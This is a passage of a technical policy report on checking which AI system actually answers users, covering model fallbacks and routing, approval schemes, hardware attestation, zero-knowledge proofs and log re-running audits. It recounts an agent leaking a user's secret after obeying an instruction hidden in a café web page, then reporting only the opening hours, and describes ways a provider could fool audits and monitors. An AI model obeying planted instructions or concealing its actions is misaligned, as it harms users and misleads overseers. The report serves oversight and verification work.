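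The hidden safeguard covered frontier LLM development, according to Anthropic's 11 June entry in the card's changelog. WinBuzzer wrongly says it altered answers to suspected distillation attempts. Anthropic lists distillation among the visible interventions, both in the passage Willison quotes and in the launch announcement.

The changelog describes the new safeguard but lists no new benchmark runs, so Fable 5's published scores probably come from the original configuration.

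The configuration soon changed again. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. The product was still called Fable 5, so tests from June and July could have the same model name but different filters.

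### What an evaluation with fallbacks measures

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, API customers can now see which Claude model produced the returned message by checking the response's model field. A marker shows where one model took over from another, and a usage record lists each attempt.

A program that checks only part of this information can still attribute an answer to the wrong model. After a fallback, the API can send later turns of the conversation directly to the fallback model for about an hour, and those turns have no handover marker. If the classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, the data at the start of the stream still names the original model. The usage record identifies the fallback in both cases. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns that statistics based on the requested model will be wrong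 whenever a fallback occurs.

Evaluators also need to record whether fallback was on. It is on by default in Anthropic's apps, but API customers have to request it and otherwise receive a refusal. *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, notes that a refusal typically scores zero, so it looks the same as a failed task. The software can be set to report an error instead.

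Suppose 20 of 100 tasks trigger the classifier, Fable 5 solves 90% of the other 80, and Opus 4.8, the fallback, solves 60% of the 20. The overall score is 84% with fallback and 72% without it, although Fable 5's weights are the same in both tests.

A test with fallback measures the combined performance of two models and the classifier that divides the work between them. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark, Anthropic reported 88.0% for Mythos 5, 82.7% for Opus 4.8 and 84.3% for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. If those trials had been typical, and Opus 4.8 had handled them from the start, Fable 5's expected score would have been about 86.9%. Its lower actual score could be due to chance. Opus 4.8 might also be weaker on the kinds of task that trigger the classifier, or have trouble finishing work that another model began.

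The mix of models answering depends on what people ask. Fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions involved a fallback, but in an Anthropic audit designed to elicit misuse, more than half the transcripts did. Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 in that audit, even though Opus 4.8 had answered some of the requests sent to Fable 5. A simulated vending business run by the testing company Andon Labs triggered no fallbacks, so its results reflect Fable 5 alone.

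A clear label helps readers interpret such scores. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked "Claude Fable 5 set to max effort with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8". The label would be more useful if it included the percentage of requests that fell back to Opus 4.8. Evaluators should also choose a specific fallback model, because Anthropic can change the one it recommends.

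The arrangements have become more complicated since June. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions again when it released Fable 5.1 in September. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Claude Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and to Opus 5 for biology or frontier LLM development, so a person who selects Opus 5.5 can get answers from three different models.

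The classifiers also process files, search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations, so two users can type the same question and get answers from different models. Anthropic says it is refining the safeguards, partly by using signals of how trustworthy an account is. An evaluator's account might then have different filters from an ordinary customer's.

### OpenAI's routing

GPT-5 in ChatGPT consisted of several models from launch. OpenAI's system card describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals such as users switching models, so which model answers a given kind of question can change even if both models stay the same. Smaller versions of the models take over when a user reaches a usage limit, so a heavy user may get a different system in the evening than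 in the morning.

Safety scores for the separate models don't give a score for the mixture. Suppose the fast model gives harmful answers to 2% of risky requests and the reasoning model to 0.5%. If the router sends 30% of those requests to the reasoning model, the overall rate is 1.55%. If it sends only 10%, the rate rises to 1.85%.

Outsiders can't always test the router through the API. GPT-5's API gave direct access to the reasoning models instead, and Willison notes that GPT-5.1 Auto, which chose between two models, wasn't available there.

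In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router for sensitive and emotional conversations. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who said the router could send individual messages to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed for these topics. He said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but The Decoder reported that users otherwise received no notice. OpenAI had a good safety reason for switching models, but a user comparing two answers might not have known that they came from different ones.

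The model a user gets also depends on their subscription. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions from free and low-cost "Go" accounts to its reasoning model. According to AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Models Explained*, by October 2026 the everyday chat model was GPT-6 Luna for these accounts and GPT-6 Sol for the more expensive Plus plan. An evaluation of "ChatGPT" therefore needs to state the plan as well as the date.

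Testing can change which model answers. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, says OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, sends suspicious cybersecurity requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. After repeated flags, Codex may reroute all of an account's requests. A security tester who triggered this would be measuring GPT-5.2 even on harmless tasks. Vaughan says the switch appears in an on-screen notice and in the response's model field.

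The model field matters if users miss the notice or don't get one. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a forum user reports turning on logging after Codex slowed down and felt different, and finding gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 in the model field. This is one person's report, but it shows how a customer can check for a reroute.

### The same model at different hosts

A model name can also refer to different systems at different companies. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. For Cohere's command-r-03-2024, the gap was 338 days. If a developer withdrew a model because of a safety problem, customers of another host might be able to keep using it for months. Groq, by contrast, automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer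 ones.

Hosts also differ in their filters and numerical precision. Azure applies a content filter by default, and Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses for gpt-oss-120b. Azure's filter probably reduces harmful answers, but nobody can predict the effect of Groq's precision without knowing what it is.

Even fallback can depend on the host. When Fable 5 launched, Bricken and colleagues wrote that the API's built-in fallback worked on Anthropic's API and on Claude Platform on AWS, but not on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. Customers on those three platforms had to program fallback themselves, or their users would see a refusal. A regulator should therefore approve a model for named hosts and require a manifest from each.

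### Ways to approve a changing set

A regulator could approve a range of settings and test only the combinations of their extreme values. If it allows filter thresholds from 0.85 to 0.90, temperatures from 0 to 1, and either 8-bit or 16-bit weights, there are 2³ = 8 combinations to test, but ten such settings would have 1,024. Vehicle regulators reduce this kind of work by grouping similar variants into families. Testing the extremes can miss the most dangerous configuration if it uses intermediate values. It also doesn't work for prompts, which have no natural order and therefore no extremes.

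For prompts and other separate options, the developer can test every pair instead of every combination. In the Heron 3 example, six well-chosen systems cover every pairing of snapshot and prompt, snapshot and filter, and prompt and filter. This halves the work but could miss a fault that occurs only with a particular combination of all three.

Testing only the least safeguarded variant can take even less work. As with a helpful-only version, if that variant fails at dangerous tasks, the result is reassuring about the other variants too. But if it succeeds, the result doesn't show whether the other variants' safeguards are strong enough. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help in making known chemical or biological weapons. Its case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depends on the classifiers, which need their own tests. Testing this way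 also means assuming that safeguards only reduce risk, but Fable 5's fallback adds a second model with its own faults.

The provider could also stamp every response with a version code linked to a full manifest, including the prompt, filters and A/B group. This would take little extra work once the provider had an accurate manifest for every variant. Investigators could then trace a harmful answer to the system that produced it. However, attackers could use readable codes to find the weakest variant, so it might be better if only the regulator could look them up. Investigators would still be relying on the provider's own claim about which system had answered, and the code wouldn't prevent the harm.

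Another option is to cap the share of users that unapproved variants can reach. This allows trials but slows improvements, and small trials can miss rare faults. The cap must apply to all unapproved variants together. If 30 independent experiments each reached a random 1% of users, about 26% of users would be in at least one. Even 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been 5 million people. A cap is also poor protection against a variant that helps people make biological weapons, because one malicious user could be enough.

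Freezing the whole system between approvals gives the clearest link between the tests and the product, but it delays safety fixes. Anthropic trained and deployed its new Fable 5 classifier within three weeks of the export-control order. Under a strict three-month freeze, the reported bypass could have remained usable for much longer unless the provider suspended the product. Providers would also save up their changes and release them together, which would make faults harder to trace. And a frozen system can still become less safe as attackers discover new ways around its filters.

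No single method is good enough for a product that changes every week. Pair testing would work well for Heron 3's main variants, with a small cap for trials and an exception for urgent fixes. Every response would carry a version code, and the approval might look like this:

| Heron 3 variant | When the provider can serve it |
|---|---|
| The six combinations from pair testing | At any time, if each passed |
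| The other six combinations of the same components | After passing a short safety test, to at most 2% of users until the full tests are complete |
| A new prompt within the change plan | After passing the plan's tests, within the same 2% total during its trial |
| New weights, new tools or a filter looser than the approved range | Only after approval |
| The 4-bit copy that failed its bridging test | Not to the public |
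| A stricter filter needed to stop an attack | Immediately, with notice to the regulator the same day and full tests within a week |

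## Attesting what is running with trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

The version code on each Heron 3 answer would come from the provider, so a dishonest provider could attach an approved code to an answer from another system. *Remote attestation* makes this harder by having a chip sign a report of which software a machine has loaded, using a key that the machine's owner can't extract. Most companies that offer attestation do so to protect customers' data, and their reports don't always identify the model. *Zero-knowledge proofs* can identify the model without a trusted chip, but a proof takes far longer to produce than the answer.

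### How a machine proves what it has loaded

Attestation usually relies on a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a processor with encrypted memory. The operating system and the machine's owner can't normally read or change what runs inside. Intel and AMD sell processors that protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer) this way, and some NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), including the H100, offer similar protection.

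Suppose a regulator wants to check a server that should be running Heron 3. When the protected environment starts, the hardware hashes the first piece of software. That software hashes the next piece before running it, and so on. A protected register keeps a running total of the hashes. No program can set the register directly, only update it by a fixed rule:

new value = H(old value, H(component))

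Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Replacing, omitting or reordering a component changes the final value, called the *measurement*. A malicious program that loads late can't restore the approved value, because it would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash.

Model weights are often too large for the start-up software to load, so a program inside the environment loads them afterwards. That program has to hash the weight files and add the result (9f3a…e21c for the approved Heron 3) to the register or to the data the chip will sign. The regulator can rely on this hash only if someone has read the program and confirmed that it hashes the same weights it uses.

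The regulator then sends the server a long random number, called a *nonce*. The chip puts the nonce and the measurement into a report and signs it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for whoever receives the report. The signature must trace back to the chip maker's certificates, the measurement must match a trusted reference value (which could come from a registry of approved hashes), and the nonce must be the one just sent. Without the nonce, a provider could save a genuine report, change the software, and keep showing the old report.

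A provider could still pass the regulator's nonce to a genuine Heron server and answer the questions from a different machine. To prevent this, software in the protected environment creates a new pair of encryption keys, keeps the private key inside, and puts a hash of the public key in the signed report. The regulator encrypts each question so that only the holder of the private key can read it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes *attested TLS*, which builds this link between the key and the report into the kind of encrypted connection websites use.

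### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation to connect a benchmark result to the model that later answers users. The auditor and the developer first check the protected environment. The auditor then sends it encrypted test code and questions, and the developer sends encrypted weights, so neither sees the other's material. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed statement in a transparency log. The statement links the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

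When the developer deploys the model, a second protected environment retrieves this statement and hashes the weights it receives. If the hashes don't match, it stops. Users can check the environment before they send anything, and each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit result. Someone who received a harmful answer could use the signed statement to show a regulator that the audited model produced it.

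The prototype ran a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a trusted execution environment. It used four processor cores and no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, then repeated the tests without the enclave and with the 16-bit model on an NVIDIA L40S GPU:

| | 4-bit model in the enclave | 4-bit model, same number of cores, no enclave | 16-bit model on a GPU |
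|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU, a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's introduction gives a cost 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure is for ordinary processor cores without the enclave. Using the enclave multiplies the cost by about 2.2, mainly because it requires renting a larger machine. An attested answer therefore costs about 48 times as much as one from the GPU.

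At these rates, an audit that generates a million tokens would cost $58 and take over six days on one machine, compared with about $1.20 and 83 minutes on the GPU. A regulator could accept that for an occasional audit of a small model, but no provider could serve the public at under two tokens per second. Most of the extra cost comes from running the model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version using protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference.

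The design lets a developer audit a 4-bit copy and serve the full model, with an attestation that the copy came from the original. Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit of the copy as a valid approximation, but in their tests the two versions differed by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU, partly because they also ran with different context sizes. The toxicity rates look similar, but they represent only 12 and 13 toxic answers out of 500. A developer would still need a bridging test to show that the copy's audit results apply to the full model.

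### Commercial services

Several companies now sell attested inference. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes a customer-side program that checks Cohere's server at every session and does not send the customer's data if a check fails. On AMD processors, the program sends its own nonce. On Intel processors, it accepts a token from Intel's attestation service that expires within minutes.

The measurements cover the firmware, the operating system, a read-only file system, the rules on which software can run, and the GPU's firmware. Cohere doesn't list the weights separately. They might be part of the measured file system, or the approved software might check their hash, but a customer who wants proof of the model's identity would have to ask Cohere.

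Cohere also chooses the approved values. It publishes them for AMD machines and records each release in Sigstore's public log, which makes a secret change harder. But a successful check shows only that the server matches what Cohere approved, which may differ from what an outside evaluator tested. A regulator would need to compare the measurements with its own list.

Microsoft's confidential inference service on Azure comes closer to what a regulator needs. According to Bicakci, its public attestation policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt.

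Phala's *Private Inference* uses one program to check seven providers, including Phala itself, Tinfoil, NEAR AI and Fortanix. Every provider returns an attestation report for Phala's gateway, a signed receipt, and a reference to the attested session with the model's server. Many of the models, such as Qwen3.8 27B, have public weights, so anyone can compute the expected hash. Phala's use through OpenRouter was still only about 648,000 tokens a day in November 2026, an amount the single GPU in Schnabl and colleagues' comparison could generate in under an hour.

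Some much larger companies use the same technology in their own products. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Apple, Google and Meta run AI services designed to hide users' data from the companies hosting them. Apple publishes the measurements of its server software in a transparency log, according to Shiina and colleagues.

A service designed for privacy might leave the weights out of its measurements because swapping them usually doesn't affect whether the surrounding software stores or forwards a conversation, which is what a customer worried about leaks needs to know. Someone checking a safety evaluation cares more about whether the weights are the ones that were evaluated. Providers could serve both purposes with the same hardware by adding hashes of the weights and prompts to the signed report.

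### OpenAI and Anthropic

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock in September 2026 and found that none offered a hardware-backed certificate linking each answer to its input, the weights and the protected environment. Anthropic and Google do sign parts of their models' reasoning, so that when a customer's program sends the reasoning back in a later request, the company can confirm that nobody has altered it. Customers can't use the signature to find out which weights produced the answer.

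OpenAI introduced Private Inference on 29 September and began testing it with a small group of business customers on 25 November. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it processes encrypted prompts in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the product as an alpha version with no published price. It covers the isolation of customer data but doesn't mention any proof of which weights are running.

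Anthropic published a technical design for confidential inference in June 2025, and Shiina and colleagues still described its work as under way in late 2026. In September 2026, the company also announced an enterprise privacy scheme that, according to 凤凰网, stores data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's encryption keys. The scheme limits who can read stored conversations, but it doesn't attest which model is running.

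The September finding therefore needs an exception for OpenAI's small pilot, but it still seems correct for Anthropic. Neither company is known to give ordinary customers a way to check that the running weights belong to the model described in a system card.

### Attesting prompts, tools and disclosures

Newer designs extend the signed evidence beyond the model. Bicakci proposes a system for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. For each application, the protected environment would sign a record linking the submitted file, a cleaned-up version of its text, the model, the scoring rules and the result. The checked configuration would include the prompt template. An applicant who appealed could have an auditor confirm that the agency had used the declared model and rules, without making either public, but the record wouldn't show that the score was fair.

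Agents need more than this because they choose tools and take actions after the software has started. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) builds a test environment for agents on Intel processors and an NVIDIA H100. For each task, KNOX creates a signed list of the relevant regulations, the expected sequence of tool calls, the permitted requests to the operating system, and the conditions for stopping. A monitoring program checks each action against the list and blocks any that the list doesn't allow. The program records every decision, and the evidence also includes a hash of the model's weights.

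Several regulators can check this evidence without trusting one another or the developer. But KNOX uses a language model to judge whether an action complies with rules such as the EU's data protection law, so attestation can prove that the model approved an action, not that the approval was correct.

CORDE, a system by Shiina and colleagues, deals with information that leaves the protected environment. It lets an agent contact an outside service only after logging exactly what the agent will send, to whom and why. The user can read the log later, and a separate protected environment keeps it so that the provider can't quietly remove entries.

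In one demonstration, a user gave an agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page hid an instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent sent it, then told the user only the opening hours. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but its log showed the user the full request, including the secret. The same kind of log could help a provider investigate misuse without reading every conversation. In the OpenAI talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali similarly argues that attestation and related methods can improve both safety and privacy.

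These additions add little overhead. On 723 agent tasks with the model Qwen3-32B, CORDE raised the average completion time from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%. This increase covers only the logging, because the comparison system already ran in a protected environment. Duddu and colleagues report an overhead of under 1% for the attestations in KNOX.

### What attestation can miss

Everyone who relies on attestation has to trust the chip maker, which could issue a certificate for a fake chip or make a chip with a hidden flaw. This is a bigger problem when the same company makes the hardware and runs the service. In the Attestable Audits prototype, Amazon provided the machine and signed the attestation. If Google attested Gemini on its own TPUs, it would be vouching for itself.

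Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. Faking a result would then require compromising every maker's hardware. But the developer would have to load its secret weights onto every type of hardware, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights.

Researchers have published attacks that need physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD have replied that their products aren't designed to stop such attacks. A provider that runs its own data centre has that access. If the concern is deception by the provider, the evidence is stronger when an independent company houses the machines.

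Even genuine hardware reports only what somebody chose to measure. For Heron 3, a useful attestation would need to cover these parts:

| Heron 3 component | What the attested system has to do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hash every file as it loads and include the result in the signed report |
| System prompt | Measure the template and the program that fills in details such as the date |
| Input and output filters | Run them in the same environment, or check the attestation of the machines that run them |
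| Router | Measure its rules, and accept only approved copies of Heron 3 and its fallback, Heron 2.5 |
| Web search | Record each request and result, because the search company's own software stays outside |

Changes after start-up are harder to detect. Suppose Heron's software reads its system prompt from a database. An engineer could edit the prompt after a successful check without changing the measurement. Checking more often wouldn't help, because the chip would sign the same start-up values each time. The software has to add each new prompt to the register before using it, or refuse any prompt that isn't on a signed list. Cohere limits later changes by making the file system read-only and allowing only approved programs to run.

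A large cluster has many more places where a change could go unnoticed. One answer from a frontier model may involve dozens of GPUs, along with machines that route requests, run filters and store parts of the conversation. Every machine that can alter the answer needs its own attestation, and the links between these machines need protection too. Phala does this in two stages, with the customer's software checking the gateway and the gateway checking the model's server. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that confidential computing did not yet support several GPUs working together. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation has since added protection for the links between GPUs, but the provider still has to attest the rest of the service.

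A successful check also applies only to the machine at the other end of that connection. A provider could run ten attested servers for customers who check and a thousand ordinary ones for everyone else. Businesses that use an API can run their own checking program, but chatbot users depend on the app to check, and the provider usually writes the app. A regulator could address this by requiring checks in every app and having an independent laboratory test them.

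### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment C to the weights W, using a secret random number r. For a question x and an answer y, the provider then proves this statement:

There are values W and r for which C = Commit(W, r) and y = M(W, x).

M stands for the model's calculation. The person checking the proof sees the commitment, the question and the answer, but not W or r. If C is the registered commitment for the evaluated Heron 3, a valid proof shows that the approved weights produced that answer. When the model picks words at random, the statement must also fix the source of randomness in advance, because otherwise the provider could generate many answers and prove only the one it preferred. The statement must include prompts and filters too.

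To create the proof, software rewrites the model as a huge set of additions and multiplications. The checker can't repeat them all, but random tests can expose an error much more cheaply. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, D. Once the provider has committed itself to D, the checker picks a random column of numbers v and tests whether

A(Bv) = Dv.

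If each table has 4,096 rows and columns, multiplying them by the standard method takes about 69 billion individual multiplications. The test takes about 50 million, and a wrong D would almost certainly fail it if the checker draws v from a large enough range. Zero-knowledge systems use related tests on committed numbers, so the checker doesn't need to see the weights. Checking is fast, but the provider has to do a lot of extra work to prepare the proof.

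These proof systems generally work with whole numbers, while AI models normally use numbers with fractional parts. The provider has to round the weights and other values, so the proof may describe a slightly different model from the one that answers users. The provider could serve the rounded model, or use a bridging test to show that the difference is small enough.

Proving times for language models have fallen, but remain long. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes on one NVIDIA A100 GPU to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model over a passage of text. The same GPU can run the model without a proof in well under a second, so the proof took more than a thousand times as long. In 2025, zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2, which is about a hundredth the size of that Llama 2 model, in under 25 seconds.

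Ansari found in September 2026 that cryptographic proofs for frontier models still added orders of magnitude too much time and computing power for commercial use. None of the four companies in Ansari's review sold such proofs. Bicakci also considered them impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

### When the cost is bearable

At 15 minutes per proof, a service with 10 million conversations a day would need 2.5 million GPU-hours daily to prove them all, or about 104,000 GPUs running continuously. That is infeasible for a 13-billion-parameter model, and a frontier model would need even more GPUs.

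Proving a single evaluation costs much less. Proving 1,000 test answers at the same speed would take 250 GPU-hours, or $500 at $2 an hour. The developer could publish the score with proof that it came from the registered weights, and nobody would have to trust a chip maker. This could suit an agreement between countries that don't trust each other's hardware, if the model is small enough.

However, the developer has to run the model to create the proof, so it sees the questions even when the test is meant to be secret. A trusted execution environment can hide them. *Homomorphic encryption*, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data, could also hide them without special hardware, but it is extremely slow. *OpenPcc* (2026) cites a system that generates about 0.2 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would take about 42 minutes. Homomorphic encryption also doesn't prove which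 model answered the questions.

Proofs could also settle disputes about small models. A harmful-content filter might be about the size of GPT-2, so a provider could prove in half a minute that the approved filter had blocked a customer's request. Some systems reduce the computation further by proving only selected parts of a calculation, which could be enough to check one important step but would leave the others unproven.

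For larger models, a regulator could ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen answers after the provider has committed to a record of all its answers. If 10% of the answers came from an unapproved model, a sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one of them, and the provider couldn't produce a valid proof for an unapproved answer. At zkLLM's speed, the 20 proofs would take about five GPU-hours. An auditor with access to the weights could rerun the same 20 requests with far less computation, so proofs are most useful when the developer won't give anyone that access.

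## Auditing deployment logs and re-running sampled requests

An auditor with the registered weights can check past answers by running the same requests again. Unlike hardware attestation, this needs no special chips. But it depends on the provider's log, so the auditor first has to establish that the log is complete and unaltered.

### What the log has to contain

The log needs enough detail for somebody else to repeat the calculation. An entry for Heron 3 might look like this:

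| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:07:22 UTC |
| Request | Full text the model received, including the system prompt and search results |
| Output | Full text, 612 tokens; filter scores attached |
| Version | Manifest heron-3-serve-0063; weights 9f3a…e21c |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0; "high" effort |
| Random seed | 88213047 |
| Computing conditions | Eight X200 chips and how they divided the work; software build e63b…58d0; batch size at each step |
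| Chain | Previous value 5d1c…08be; new value a07e…33f2 |

The *seed* is the starting value for the random numbers used to choose words, so the same seed always gives the same numbers. The log has to include the search results because a web page may have changed by the time of the audit.

The chain value in the last row makes later edits detectable. Each new chain value combines the previous one with a hash of the current entry, as in hardware attestation. If an engineer edits an entry, its chain value and all later ones change. The provider could recalculate the whole chain to hide the edit, so it should send the latest value to the regulator or a public log every few minutes. An edited log would then conflict with a value the provider can't change.

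A chain can't show that the provider left an answer out from the start, but billing records can help. If the log shows 6.0 billion output tokens for paying customers on a day when the provider billed them for 6.6 billion, either about 9% of the billed tokens are missing from the log or the provider overcharged.

Hardware use gives a rougher estimate of total traffic, but it also covers free users. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per active weight for each token, so the auditor can estimate the computation needed for the logged traffic and compare it with the computation the chips performed. Because chips are rarely fully busy, this comparison would reveal a large hidden service but not 1% of traffic missing from the logs.

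The provider could also answer with a cheap model, run the approved one afterwards, and log only the second answer. The totals might look right and a re-run would match the log, even though the user never saw the logged answer. Receipts would help expose this. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026), the server sends a commitment to some of the model's internal values with every answer. If Heron's receipts also covered the answer's text, a user could show that the logged answer differed from the one they received.

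### Why the same weights can give different answers

Once the provider has committed to the log, the auditor picks entries using random numbers that the provider couldn't predict. The provider can't give these requests special treatment, because it answered them before anyone chose them. The auditor then loads weights that match the registered hash and feeds in each request together with its logged answer.

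Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the model can process all the words of a finished answer at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking is three to five times faster. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on untrusted computers, reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation.

Re-running a request won't always reproduce an honest provider's logged answer, because rounding errors depend on the order of addition. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

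The order of additions usually changes because the server groups requests from different customers into batches. The software may divide up its sums differently for a batch of 8 than for a batch of 50, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can't see or control. Different chips and software versions also change the rounding.

Most of these differences are tiny, but one can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most probable word. The auditor therefore makes the model follow the logged answer word by word and measures the disagreement at each step.

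### Comparing results that don't match exactly

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal values. After every 32 tokens, the server records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, because rounding affects large values least, and compresses them into 258 bytes. The auditor recalculates the values and rejects the answer if more than 38 differ in scale. Two further limits apply to smaller differences.

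Ong and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, two types of chip and several versions of the software. Honest runs had at most 28 differences. Using a different model produced at least 125, and adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests, but they covered only about 1,200 answers for each combination of chips, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.25%.

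The fingerprints take up little storage. At 600 output tokens per conversation, Heron's 10 million daily conversations would require about 48 GB a day.

Ong and colleagues expect small prompt edits and light fine-tuning to be much harder for TOPLOC to detect than larger changes, and they found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions. A provider could also write the answer with a cheap model and then get valid fingerprints by running the approved model over the finished text, because the fingerprints show that the approved model processed the text but not that it generated it.

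DiFR closes much of this gap by using the seed. Software often chooses each word by giving every candidate a score, adding a random number generated from the seed, and picking the highest total. Suppose Heron scores "safe" at 4.0 and "fine" at 3.9, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.5. The totals are 4.2 and 4.4, so the answer should contain "fine". If the log contains "safe", the auditor records a difference of 0.2. Rounding usually changes the choice only when the totals are almost equal, so these differences tend to be rare and small if the provider is honest.

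When requests were re-run with the right seed, more than 98% of tokens matched. Using 300 tokens, Karvonen and colleagues' method, DiFR, could almost perfectly separate 4-bit models from genuine 16-bit ones while limiting false alarms to 1%. Detection was harder when only the model's working memory of the conversation was stored at 8 bits, and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second version of DiFR compares compressed internal values, as TOPLOC does. It needed two tokens to detect a 4-bit model and used 25% to 75% less data than existing methods.

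The results depend on how closely the auditor's setup matches the provider's. When the auditor allowed for several kinds of chip, the basic test could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in one Qwen model. A different scoring rule fixed this. For the same model, switching to another legitimate software package caused differences about as large as the 8-bit memory did. The regulator should decide before the audit whether such a difference is acceptable, as with a bridging test.

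Neither method fully handles *speculative decoding*, in which a small model drafts words and the large one checks them. This is a common way to speed up a service, so an auditor would need a version of the test written for the provider's form of speculative decoding.

### Exact re-runs

Another approach is to remove the variation. Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the software gave identical results in 1,000 runs of a small Qwen model, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, later cut the slowdown to about 34% with their own version, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

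Several 2026 systems try to reduce the overhead further. *LLM-42* (2026) generates words normally, checks them in a fixed order and goes back if they differ. It can do this for selected requests only, but that wouldn't save much here because nobody knows in advance which requests the auditor will pick. *CoRun* (2026) processes prompts one at a time and uses a standard batch shape for generating answers. *Vosti* (2026) reports speeds comparable to ordinary serving software when most of the work is generating answers.

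Even so, two programs that each give repeatable results can produce different outputs for the same request, as *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out. The auditor therefore still needs the provider's software or an exact imitation of it.

A less burdensome option may be to leave the serving software unchanged and record the conditions it runs under. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary serving software on NVIDIA chips gave identical results when the chip type, weights, software, division of work between chips and batch size were the same. The exceptions were some models with weights stored as whole numbers, because part of their software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Only the batch size normally changes from moment to moment, and logging it takes one number per step.

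Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA chips. In one test, on part of a small Qwen model, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values. It doesn't yet cover the mixture-of-experts design that most frontier models use, in which only some of the weights process each token. Cankaya expects the extension to be straightforward, because the program already imitates every kind of arithmetic in the code of one such Qwen model.

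Exact matching makes the test pass or fail, so a dishonest provider can't pass off a discrepancy as rounding error. It can also expose missing log entries, because rounding can depend on how many requests a server processes together. If the server processed 12 requests in a batch and the provider logged only 10, re-running those 10 may produce different rounding. This doesn't always work, because some batch sizes produce identical results, and it doesn't work at all with software designed to give the same results at every batch size.

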